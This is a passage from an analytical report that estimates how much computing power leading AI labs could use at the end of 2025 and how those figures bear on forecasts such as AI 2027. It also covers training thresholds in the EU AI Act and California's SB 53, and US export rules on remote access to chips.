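| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $2.4 billion, if the reported $6.8 billion for the year is right |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion |

If spending had grown smoothly from its 2024 level, it would also have been about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. There is therefore little sign of an unusual rush at the end of 2025, and the large increases came in 2026.

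Cheaper chips are a better explanation. Anthropic's spending at the turn of the year was probably about halfway between the fourth-quarter and first-quarter levels, or $11.6 billion a year. How many chips Anthropic could rent for that amount depends on the price.

| Average price per H100e-hour | H100e that $11.6 billion a year would rent |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1.32 million |
| $1.11 | 1.19 million (Epoch AI's estimate) |
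| $1.34 | 0.99 million |
| $1.95 | 0.68 million |

The $1.34 per H100e-hour is Epoch AI's estimate of what Meta paid for rented chips in late 2025. Trainium2 was probably cheaper, since OpenAI's Trainium contract implies about $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year, which on Trainium2 chips would be roughly $0.95 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic paid that for its Trainium2 and $1.34 for everything else, it paid an average of about $1.16 and had 1.14 million H100e.

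That is only 4 percent below Epoch AI's estimate, so OpenAI's memo seems to have been roughly right. The comparison is uncertain because the fourth-quarter figure combines a press report with the filing, and the two may define compute spending differently. But if spending rose every quarter, it was between $2.0 billion and $3.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. The annual rate at the end of the year would then have been between $10.9 billion and $13.6 billion, enough to rent 1.07 to 1.34 million H100e at $1.16 per hour each.

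The $6.8 billion also fits Anthropic's other results. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). With revenue of about $4.6 billion, its costs were at least $12.6 billion, and compute would have been roughly half of that.

In investment research, Peterson (2026) added up Anthropic's announced deals and reached a higher estimate of its capacity, 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. If that is IT power, Anthropic had about 1.7 million H100e, at the top of Epoch AI's interval, and paid less than $0.80 an hour for each. But Peterson probably counted the power used by whole sites. Dividing by 1.4 to remove cooling and other overheads gives 1.43 gigawatts, almost the same as the memo's figure.

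### Google DeepMind and Meta: guessing a share

For labs inside larger companies, the total number of chips is fairly well known, but the lab's share is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three-quarters of them TPUs, and that 69 percent, or 3.42 million, were running. DeepMind's share of those running is largely a guess.

Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of this was for DeepMind's models, because Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and that they and DeepMind's research used 57 percent of the other half:

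3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35 percent comes from a comparison with competitors. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did and used less than a million H100e for all its inference, so Google's business customers probably used less than a million too. The comparison depends on Google serving its customers about as efficiently as Anthropic does.

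Epoch AI uses Google's accounts for the 57 percent figure. In 2025, Google's parent company spent $16.8 billion on a category that is mostly shared AI research, which is equal to almost 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development budget. DeepMind also pays much less than OpenAI for computing power, because it mainly uses Google's own chips and no cloud company takes a profit. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went on compute, it would pay for about a million H100e for research alone. But the category also includes legal costs, personnel departments and philanthropy, and Google doesn't say how much of it is compute.

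SemiAnalysis separately estimates that DeepMind's training used about 40 percent of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. If half of the compute went to the cloud business and 40 percent to training, only 10 percent would be left for search, advertising, maps, translation and users of the Gemini app. Google has not said whether its "half" refers to electricity, money or computing power, so a difference in measures might explain part of the conflict.

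Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for Meta. The company owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52 percent of the running compute to Meta's AI research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Adding rented chips brings the estimate for the lab to just under 1 million H100e. Epoch AI calls its range for the lab's share, 33 to 80 percent, "pretty rough".

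Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business of social media and advertising. Most of its AI chips may still have gone elsewhere, because the core business also needs ordinary servers and buildings. If 70 percent of the spending was on AI, the core business could take 51 percent of all spending, including everything not spent on AI, and still use only 30 percent of the AI budget. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to Meta's AI lab, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

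Meta also had rental contracts worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but few of them had started. Epoch AI inferred this partly from CoreWeave's accounts. Only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each made up more than 10 percent of CoreWeave's $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full contract's quarterly cost.

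SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because its parent company has published chip counts for Colossus. The main uncertainty is whether any of the 110,000 additional chips in the second phase of Colossus 2 were already running in December 2025.

### Can anyone say which lab was ahead?

Epoch AI published these estimates with the launch of the Users tally.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
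|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements on Colossus |

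Epoch AI's methodology page lists SpaceXAI at 635,000 rather than 615,000, which does not change its rank. The tally excludes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI labs and all Chinese developers.

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is too small to rely on. The two would be level if DeepMind used 51 percent of Google's running chips rather than 46 percent, and Google has published nothing that shows which share is closer to the truth. If SemiAnalysis is right that training alone took 40 percent, DeepMind would match OpenAI by using only another 11 percent for inference. There is roughly a 60 percent chance that OpenAI was ahead, assuming the two estimates are independent and each is about as likely to be too high as too low by a given percentage.

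The same calculation gives about a 92 percent chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, even though their intervals also overlap. The true chance is probably higher, because some errors would affect both labs' estimates. For example, if OpenAI measured whole sites both in its own figures and in the memo, both estimates are too high and OpenAI is still ahead. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money by then.

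### Who gets credit for partner-hosted inference

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, while its estimate for Anthropic includes the chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for theirs. Epoch AI follows the labs' own accounts in treating them differently.

When a business paid a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic recorded the full $100 as revenue, then paid for the chips and gave the cloud company a share. Before 2026, when a business paid $100 to use an OpenAI model on Azure, OpenAI recorded about $20 as revenue, and Microsoft kept the rest and paid for the chips.

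Accountants call a company a principal if it records the full price as revenue, and an agent if it records only its cut. Before Anthropic's filing became public, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would examine this choice closely. OpenAI estimated that its own method would have reduced Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. The choice affects which of the chips running Claude Epoch AI counts, but not how many chips run Claude.

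Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's chips could add up to about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. In May 2026, it expected a similar addition to Anthropic's total from the chips cloud companies use to serve Claude. By September it had concluded that Anthropic's reported spending already includes these chips, and that they were only about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It based the 10 percent estimate on the $360 million Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies as their share of Claude sales. If that was roughly a third of the sales, customers bought about $1 billion of Claude through cloud companies, or between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's inference revenue. Serving those customers took a much smaller share of Anthropic's total compute, because most of it went to research.

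These estimates make it possible to compare the labs by a single rule.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published estimates | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 68% |
| Leave out partner-hosted inference for both | 1.74 million H100e | 1.07 million H100e | 61% |
| Include it for both | 2.18 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 55% |

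Anthropic was therefore probably further behind OpenAI than the published estimates suggest. It is better to leave out partner-hosted inference when judging how much research a lab could do, and to include it when judging how widely people use the lab's models. Including it also makes OpenAI easier to compare with DeepMind, whose total includes the chips Google Cloud uses to sell Gemini.

The rule will matter more for the end of 2026. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so partner-hosted chips may now be a much larger part of its total compute. Microsoft, by contrast, stopped sharing such revenue with OpenAI in April, which weakens the case for counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's.

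### Other choices that change the totals

Epoch AI often has to decide who uses a campus without seeing the contract. Crediting Project Rainier to Anthropic is reasonable, since Amazon is widely reported to have built the site for it, but estimates based on one campus can be far off. Epoch AI estimated from the construction at Rainier that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total. It cut the estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon published figures, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for Epoch AI's chip-sales data. The difference is about 700,000 H100e, which is more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet.

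The delay between sale and installation is another weak point. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 1.5 to six months, and applies a single delay to all of a company's chips in each run of the model. Suppose a company has bought 3 million H100e, including 1 million more than a year ago. If every chip takes a year to install, 1 million are running now. But if a third of the chips are installed immediately and the rest take a year, about 1.67 million are running. Applying a typical delay to every chip can therefore make the estimate much too low when purchases are growing quickly.

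The Users tally includes rented chips that are idle, so two labs with the same total may get very different amounts of work from their chips. The labs publish too little about utilisation for Epoch AI to correct for this.

Year-end estimates also miss changes in who uses the chips during the year, such as the one at Colossus 1 in May 2026. By the end of 2026, the tallies by owner and by developer could differ widely for SpaceX. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. Together with Colossus 1, that would give SpaceX nearly four times what it had in Memphis at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's enlarged order would probably take 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e of the combined total, Google's about 280,000, and a smaller contract with the start-up Reflection AI perhaps 50,000. That would leave SpaceX's own lab with roughly 450,000 to 810,000, about as much as it had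 a year earlier.

### How far the numbers have moved since

The estimates for December 2025 are already badly out of date. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and probably more than any of the five labs had at the end of 2025. Those chips will take months to install, and several labs will share them.

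Anthropic's filing allows a rough update for one lab. Of the $9.86 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion was for short-term capacity, most of it probably from SpaceX. At the $3.30 per H100e-hour implied by the June terms, and with 2,208 hours in the quarter, that would rent:

$5.0 billion ÷ ($3.30 × 2,208 hours) ≈ 690,000 H100e

The other $4.86 billion would rent 1.6 million H100e at $1.34 an hour or 2.0 million at $1.11. Anthropic therefore had roughly 2.3 to 2.7 million H100e on average during the quarter, about twice as many as at the end of 2025. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed prices, and applying the $1.11 rate to the whole bill would give 4.0 million.

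At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, 2.3 to 2.7 million H100e would need 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts. Some forecasts put Anthropic at 5 gigawatts or more by the end of 2026. To reach that, it would have to nearly double its average third-quarter capacity by December. That is possible, since Amazon and SpaceX both planned large deliveries for the last months of the year, but a few late buildings would make the forecasts wrong.

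## Accessible compute in forecasts and in law

Forecasters use estimates of the labs' compute to predict how fast AI will improve. Lawmakers have mostly chosen other measures, such as the computation used to train one model or the developer's revenue, although a new American export rule counts chips by who can use them.

### How much room OpenAI and Anthropic have to grow

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's September figures for the two labs add up to 2.9 million H100e, or 18 percent of the higher total and 24 percent of the lower.

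Epoch AI calls the remaining compute "headroom." While it lasts, the two labs' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips, because they can rent chips that others would have used. Anthropic did this when it took over Colossus 1, which gave it more compute without adding to the world's total. But long-term contracts cover much of the headroom, and competition for the rest raises prices. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

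To illustrate how quickly the headroom could run out, Epoch AI supposes that the two labs start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

| Year | Two labs' compute | World's compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 27% |
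| 2 | 3.2 | 9 | 36% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 27 | 47% |
| 4 | 51.2 | 81 | 63% |
| 5 | 204.8 | 243 | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent in five. The five labs Epoch AI tracks had about 38 percent of the 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, so if they all grew this fast, their combined share would reach 100 percent in less than three and a half years.

The illustration is not a forecast, and the world total could hardly triple five years in a row. Starting from 16 million H100e, it would reach 3.9 billion. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the Shackelford campus, those chips would draw about 1,500 gigawatts, more than all the generating capacity in the United States. Later chips will be more efficient, but probably not by enough to sustain tripling for five years.

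Once the labs are using all the existing compute they can get, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double annually. By its figures for 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7 times while the hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70 percent, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. At that rate of improvement, installing four times as much compute takes about 2.5 times as much money. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $2.5 trillion in 2028 and over $6 trillion in 2029.

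Epoch AI thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect AI progress to stop without that speedup. Constant spending would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and labs could continue research with the compute they had.

Anthropic shows little sign yet of using up the headroom. Its compute roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If the world total was tripling each year, the total also doubled in that time, and Anthropic's share barely changed. But if Anthropic paid the lower long-term price even for its short-term capacity, it bought more compute than that, and its share grew by about two-thirds.

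### What AI 2027 assumed

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a leading company automates AI research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Its compute forecast has been one of its more accurate parts. The scenario projected that the world's stock of compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, reaching 100 million H100 equivalents by December 2027. It also projected that compute use would become more concentrated, with OpenAI's share rising from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent and Anthropic's from 4 percent to 11 percent.

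| | AI 2027's figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | About 385,000 H100e |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 360,000 H100e | About 209,000 H100e |
| World, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Leading company's average during 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million H100e (OpenAI, assuming steady growth) |
| Leading company's compute bill in 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
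| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) |

AI 2027's starting estimates of compute were too high for both labs, but OpenAI caught up with the scenario during 2025. OpenAI's plans for 2027 also resemble the scenario, since it expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI. At Abilene's efficiency, 12 gigawatts would power about 15 million H100e, the amount AI 2027 gave the leading company for the last quarter of 2027.

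AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run, for which AI 2027's forecast may have been too high by a factor of about eight. The project's best guess was that no company had done a run much larger than GPT-4.5's, though it was very unsure. AI 2027 had assumed that the leading company would put 40 percent of its compute into training runs and only about 5 percent into experiments. Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 suggests a very different split. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because AI 2027's training share includes runs that never led to a released model.

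Total compute was easier to forecast than what a lab would do with it. The results for 2025 also show that compute translated loosely into other kinds of progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. Across all the quantitative predictions, AI Futures Project estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. These assessments predate the much stronger models of 2026.

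### Does more compute mean better models?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. By May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Meta was still spending heavily to catch up. The compute ranking therefore correctly placed the top three labs ahead of Meta, but it also placed DeepMind ahead of Anthropic, which had perhaps a quarter less compute than DeepMind.

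Accessible compute was worse at predicting revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than its compute could have grown. At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned about $7,600 a year for each H100e it used, compared with about $11,500 at OpenAI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $25,000 to $30,000 a year per H100e. The companies account for cloud sales differently, which explains some of the gap between them but not why Anthropic's figure more than tripled.

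One reason for the weak match is that the leading labs were close together. OpenAI had about 46 percent more compute than Anthropic. A lab that quadruples its compute every year grows that much in just over three months, so a building finished late or a good research idea could easily outweigh the difference. By the same measure, SpaceXAI, with about a third of OpenAI's compute, was nine months behind OpenAI. AI Futures Project thought the top American companies were zero to two months apart in capability at the end of 2025. AI 2027 had expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead at that point.

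How each lab allocates its compute may matter even more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which would leave about 870,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it divided its chips the same way in December 2025, it had at least 790,000 H100e for R&D, and OpenAI's lead in research compute was at most about 10 percent, much smaller than its lead in total compute.

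Better algorithms can also make up for having fewer chips, and labs need skilled researchers to find those algorithms. Meta had plenty of chips, but when it decided to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages as well as "industry-leading levels of compute", evidently thinking that neither would be enough alone.

The case for using compute as a predictor is stronger over longer periods and when the differences in compute are larger. A lab with ten times as many chips can test many more ideas, train larger models and serve more people, and its competitors are unlikely to make up the whole difference with cleverness. Compute could also become more important as AI takes over research work. AI 2027 forecast that experiments would grow from 4 percent of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 35 percent in late 2027, because a company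 with plenty of automated researchers is limited mainly by the number of chips it has for testing their ideas.

However, part of the correlation between compute and good models exists because good models help a lab get more compute. Anthropic's models sold well in early 2026, and the company used the money to rent more chips. A forecaster who compared the labs at the end of 2026 would find that Anthropic had much more compute and would have to work out how much of it resulted from the company's success.

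Accessible compute is a useful input to a forecast of the whole field, though AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, rather than from the amount of compute. Accessible compute is much less useful for predicting which of three labs within a few months of each other will win.

### Laws that count training or revenue

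The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Both laws place their duties on the company that develops the model. If OpenAI trains a model at Abilene, the operations count toward OpenAI's model even though Oracle owns the chips.

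A rented fleet passes these thresholds quickly. At 30 percent of peak 8-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,979 trillion × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ seconds on one H100 ≈ 47 million H100e-hours

| Threshold | H100e-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time using all of Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 4.7 million | $9 million | About 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ (California) | 47 million | $94 million | About 2 days |

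A start-up could cross California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by renting 20,000 H100s for about 100 days. The thresholds therefore identify developers of large models but are a poor measure of how much compute a developer has. OpenAI could pass 10²⁶ operations with a small part of its fleet, while a company with a million chips would never reach that number if it trained only small models.

SB 53 adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. These apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets a $500 million revenue threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models.

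OpenAI and Anthropic meet either test many times over. The choice of test matters more for a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has customers, which would meet the spending test but not the revenue test. The result of the revenue test could also depend on accounting. Suppose customers pay $1 billion a year for a developer's models through a cloud company. A developer that records the full amount is over the limit, but one that records only a 20 percent share, as OpenAI used to on Azure, has $200 million in revenue and may be under it.

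US export law also briefly included a training-compute threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that required a license to export the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

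### Export rules for rented chips

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country, because using the chips without moving them across a border did not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

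AI 2027 estimated that China used about 14 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, although its four largest technology companies owned only 9 percent. The other 5 percent or so was about 425,000 H100 equivalents, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, though some may have been smuggled chips.

On November 19, 2026, BIS changed its policy to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions through "data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the data center receiving them will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

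The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100e

This is a limit on accessible compute, because it counts the chips a customer may use, regardless of who owns them. It applies whether the customer trains a model on the chips or leaves them idle. It is also far stricter than the training thresholds. At 30 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than eight months to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations and about seven years to reach California's 10²⁶.

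The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among its linked buildings. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying recipients and users with American headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore find it easier than foreign competitors to get chips in those countries.

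The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate remote access directly rather than through the export of the chips. The House passed it in January 2026, and the Senate had not voted by July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The text that the House took up on January 12, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers foreign persons who use an American-controlled item over a network from another location. It does not say which chips or countries BIS should restrict.

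When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for training AI models on remote chips. The November rule seems to avoid this problem by regulating what happens to exported chips. The bill would still give BIS a firmer legal basis and could cover chips that never leave the United States.

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power is not an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

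### Cloud companies as inspectors

A government that wants to know who is training large models could ask the companies that rent out the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal.

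A year later BIS tried a milder approach, adding a red flag to its guidance for cloud companies that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The red flag was part of the same framework as the license requirement for model weights. BIS has now removed that requirement, so the red flag has little effect.

BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, requires applicants for licenses to send certain chips to China to show that the recipient will check its customers and block unauthorised remote users. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer models trained on them to users not named in the license, unless BIS agrees, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing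 Commodities*.

In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said that America's adversaries should not get around export controls by "renting what they can't buy", according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Cloud companies can easily accept a voluntary system, but a company that reports a large customer may lose that customer's business.

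*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for compute providers. They would keep records of large AI customers, help verify what those customers tell regulators, and restrict access for customers who break the rules. There are only a few large providers, and they already record which customer uses which chips and for how long. No country has adopted the full proposal.

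Privacy is one objection. Without reading a customer's data, a provider can count the customer's chips and hours from its bills, and can probably distinguish a large synchronous run from ordinary inference by the pattern of network traffic. But a regulator could learn little about a large lab from the bills alone. OpenAI uses 47 million H100e-hours at Abilene about every two days, whether it is training one model or running thousands of experiments. To find out which, the provider would have to look more closely at what the customer is doing, which would put more of the customer's secrets at risk.

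Customers can also divide their work among several clouds. The November rule adds up chips across linked data centers, but a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and stay below the limit at each, if those sites had no other restricted customers. If the customer could train on all 7,000 chips without losing speed, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The slow connections between clouds would make this harder, but methods such as DiLoCo need much less communication than ordinary training.

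The same problem exists for customers that aren't trying to hide anything. OpenAI uses many suppliers, and if it pretrains a model in one cloud and fine-tunes it in another, no single supplier can calculate the total computation used. A regulator would have to combine the suppliers' reports or rely on OpenAI's own total, which it could check against the suppliers' records.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and would lose money if a report delayed its next model. They also compete with it, so they might gain from the delay. A regulator could not easily tell whether a provider was reporting too little to protect its investment or too much to hurt a rival. Detailed monitoring would also give these companies more information about a competitor's plans than they already get as suppliers and investors. An independent auditor could examine the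 records instead, though the provider would still have to collect them.

### Who could cut off a lab's compute

A supplier's power to withdraw chips depends mostly on the contract. SpaceX's right to end its contract on 90 days' notice is unusually broad, but SpaceX cannot use it before January 2027. The large cloud companies would ordinarily need a serious breach, such as unpaid bills, to end a multi-year reservation early. A lender could also seize the chips if their owner defaulted.

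The training-threshold laws give officials little direct power over chips. California enforces SB 53 through fines. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but the developer could still use the same rented chips for something else.

Export law comes closer to a power to cut off compute, though the November rule is aimed at Chinese companies rather than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Data centers that were already providing these companies with more than the permitted amount of compute have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot turn off a data center in Malaysia, but it can stop the owner from getting more American chips. An operator that wants to expand would probably give up its Chinese customers first. Morrison Foerster calls some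 of the rule's claims about earlier deals of this kind "contestable", so some operators may challenge the rule. The public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.
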